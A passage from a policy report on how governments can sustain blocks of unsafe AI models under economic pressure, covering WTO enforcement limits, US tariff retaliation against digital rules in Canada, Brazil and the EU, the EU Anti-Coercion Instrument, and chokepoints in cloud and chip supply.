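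Compliance with WTO rulings was patchy even when the appeals system worked. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) shows the United States still reporting on its progress in a copyright case it lost in 2000. EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) shows the EU still addressing a 2006 ruling on genetically modified crops. A WTO ruling can't make the loser pay for past losses. At most, it lets the winner withdraw trade benefits of equal value in future.

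Trade law therefore does little to restrain a large country that applies economic pressure. A small country has more reason to follow it, because a narrow and well-documented measure gives the developer's home state less excuse to retaliate.

### American retaliation over digital rules

The United States has acted against foreign digital rules without waiting for WTO rulings. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burden American technology companies. In August he threatened to impose tariffs on countries that kept such rules and to limit exports of American chips to them.

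| Target of the pressure | Disputed rule or act | Threatened | Imposed | What the other side changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, June 2025 | 3 percent tax on large digital companies | New tariffs | Two-day break in trade talks | Dropped the tax |
| Brazil, from July 2025 | Court orders against social networks, and the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro | 50 percent tariff | 50 percent tariff on many goods; visa bans and sanctions | Neither the orders nor the trial |
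| EU, 2025 | Fines and rules for online platforms | Tariffs and a trade investigation | Visa bans on five Europeans | Ruled out network fees, but kept its platform laws |
| Britain, January 2026 | Possible block of X over Grok's images | Sanctions, by one member of Congress | Nothing immediate | Ofcom opened its investigation anyway |

Canada gave in on the evening before the first payments under its tax were due, but Brazil held out. Trump's letter announcing the tariff on Brazil cited "secret and unlawful" censorship orders to American platforms as well as the Bolsonaro trial, and the State Department revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had suspended X the year before. Brazil's courts still convicted Bolsonaro in September. In November Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods as Americans complained about grocery prices, and in December the United States lifted its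 financial sanctions on Moraes.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. Washington then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the Trade Representative investigate foreign practices and impose duties in response. One such investigation of Brazil, opened in July 2025, covered digital trade and electronic payments, among other complaints. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Brazil asked on 24 November for a panel on duties that followed two Section 301 investigations. McLoone's *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil* (2026) reports that the United States objected. A WTO member can block only the first request for a panel, so Brazil can have one if it asks again, as Antigua did in 2003. But if the United States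 lost, it could still appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and so keep the ruling from taking effect.

In the European case, the United States targeted individuals. On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the EU fined X €120 million, it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the United States. One of the campaigners was Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later counted Grok's sexualised images of children. The EU kept enforcing its laws and fined Google €890 million in July 2026. That fine was far below the legal maximum. Fear of retaliation may be part of the reason, but there is no public evidence that it was.

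Dependence on the American market may explain some of the difference between these outcomes. Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while Brazil sends about an eighth. It was also easier for Canada's government to drop a tax than for Brazil's to tell independent judges to end a trial.

Even a modest retaliatory tariff could cost a sender more than its block costs the developer. Suppose a country that accounts for 2 percent of the invented developer's sales blocks it for a year, and the home state responds with tariffs that cut the country's $30 billion of exports by a tenth. The developer would lose $400 million in revenue, while the country's exporters would lose $3 billion. A government that expects this may decide against the block or never mention it in public.

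### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law for responding to this kind of pressure, took effect in December 2023. The Commission began preparing it in early 2021, after pressure from both China and the first Trump administration, and proposed it in December 2021. That same month, before the EU could use the law, China stopped clearing Lithuanian goods through customs and pressed multinationals to drop Lithuanian suppliers because Lithuania had let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese".

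The law defines coercion as a trade or investment measure, imposed or threatened, meant to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months. Member states then decide by qualified majority whether coercion occurred, usually within eight to ten weeks, and the EU tries to negotiate. If talks fail, the Commission can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, shut companies out of public contracts or suspend intellectual property rights, unless a qualified majority of member states objects. The EU could therefore respond to a tariff on European cars by restricting American cloud companies.

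The instrument went unused in its first two years. The EU came closest to using it in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. French president Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to consider using it, but Trump withdrew the threat within days. The prospect of European countermeasures may have influenced him, but so may falling share prices and talks within NATO.

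The instrument would be of little use against some losses of access to AI. *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing* (Székely, 2024) finds that EU law is not ready to counter the unintended effects of other countries' export controls. Europeans lost access to the model in the Fable shutdown of June 2026, but the order would not have met the definition of coercion because Washington was making a demand of Anthropic, not of the EU.

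It is also unclear whether international law forbids economic coercion. Székely cites a 1970 UN declaration against using economic measures to make another state give up its sovereign rights, but the declaration is not binding. He notes that the United States supported a broad reading of the declaration when Arab oil producers embargoed it in 1973. He also notes that public discourse tends to treat Western trade restrictions as defensive and similar Chinese ones as coercive. If a country outside the EU banned foreign AI to change the laws of the AI's home state, the ban could qualify as coercion under the EU's definition.

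### Who depends on whom

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that many global networks are too lopsided to support economists' earlier expectation that countries trading heavily with each other would be more careful about conflict because both would lose from it. Traffic flows through a few hubs, and the state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected many Iranian banks under an EU order that Washington had pushed for.

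AI has several such hubs. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, account for roughly 60 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure, and American law can require them to hand over data stored abroad. The developer of a hosted model can see what its customers type, and its home state may be able to demand those records. More countries have leverage over the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in the United States, but they are made in Taiwanese factories that depend on Dutch machines. Washington has therefore needed Dutch cooperation to keep those machines from China.

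Most governments that might block an unsafe model have no comparable hub of their own, and they also lose the model's benefits when they block it. Suppose customers in one country pay the invented developer $33 million a month for a service that is worth $100 million to them. A block would cost the developer about $20 million a month, after savings on computing, and the customers $67 million. If the model also runs hospital records or tax offices, the developer knows that the government will find it very hard to keep the block in place.

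A good substitute reduces what the block costs customers. If they can switch to a rival that is 90 percent as useful for the same price, they lose only $10 million a month plus the expense of switching, while the developer still loses $20 million. Governments can prepare by keeping a second supplier for important services and running open-weight models on local servers. These measures reduce dependence on a single developer but not on chips, and a substitute may have its own safety faults.

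China's treatment of Nvidia shows how substitutes can make a state less dependent on the company it is pressuring. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips, days after accusing the company of breaking antitrust law. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington research institute, argues that Beijing felt able to give up the chips because it believed Chinese ones had become good enough. China had once provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, but American export controls had already cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 percent and given local chipmakers a chance to grow. One of them, Cambricon, had seen its revenue rise by 4,300 percent.

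CEPA concludes that export controls speed up the growth of rival suppliers, so using a chokepoint tends to weaken it. But the article does not settle whether Chinese chips are competitive, and Chinese companies were still renting American chips in Southeast Asia more than a year later. Few other countries could afford to build a rival chip industry.

Smaller countries can act together instead. If ten countries of the same size blocked the invented developer, it would lose $200 million a month, while customers in each country would lose no more than if their country had acted alone. To retaliate, the home state would have to put tariffs on all ten, which would raise prices for its own consumers. It would probably try to split the group by offering one member an exemption or threatening the one that exports most to it. The ten governments would therefore need to agree beforehand to share the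 cost of retaliation, for instance by compensating the member whose exporters lose most.
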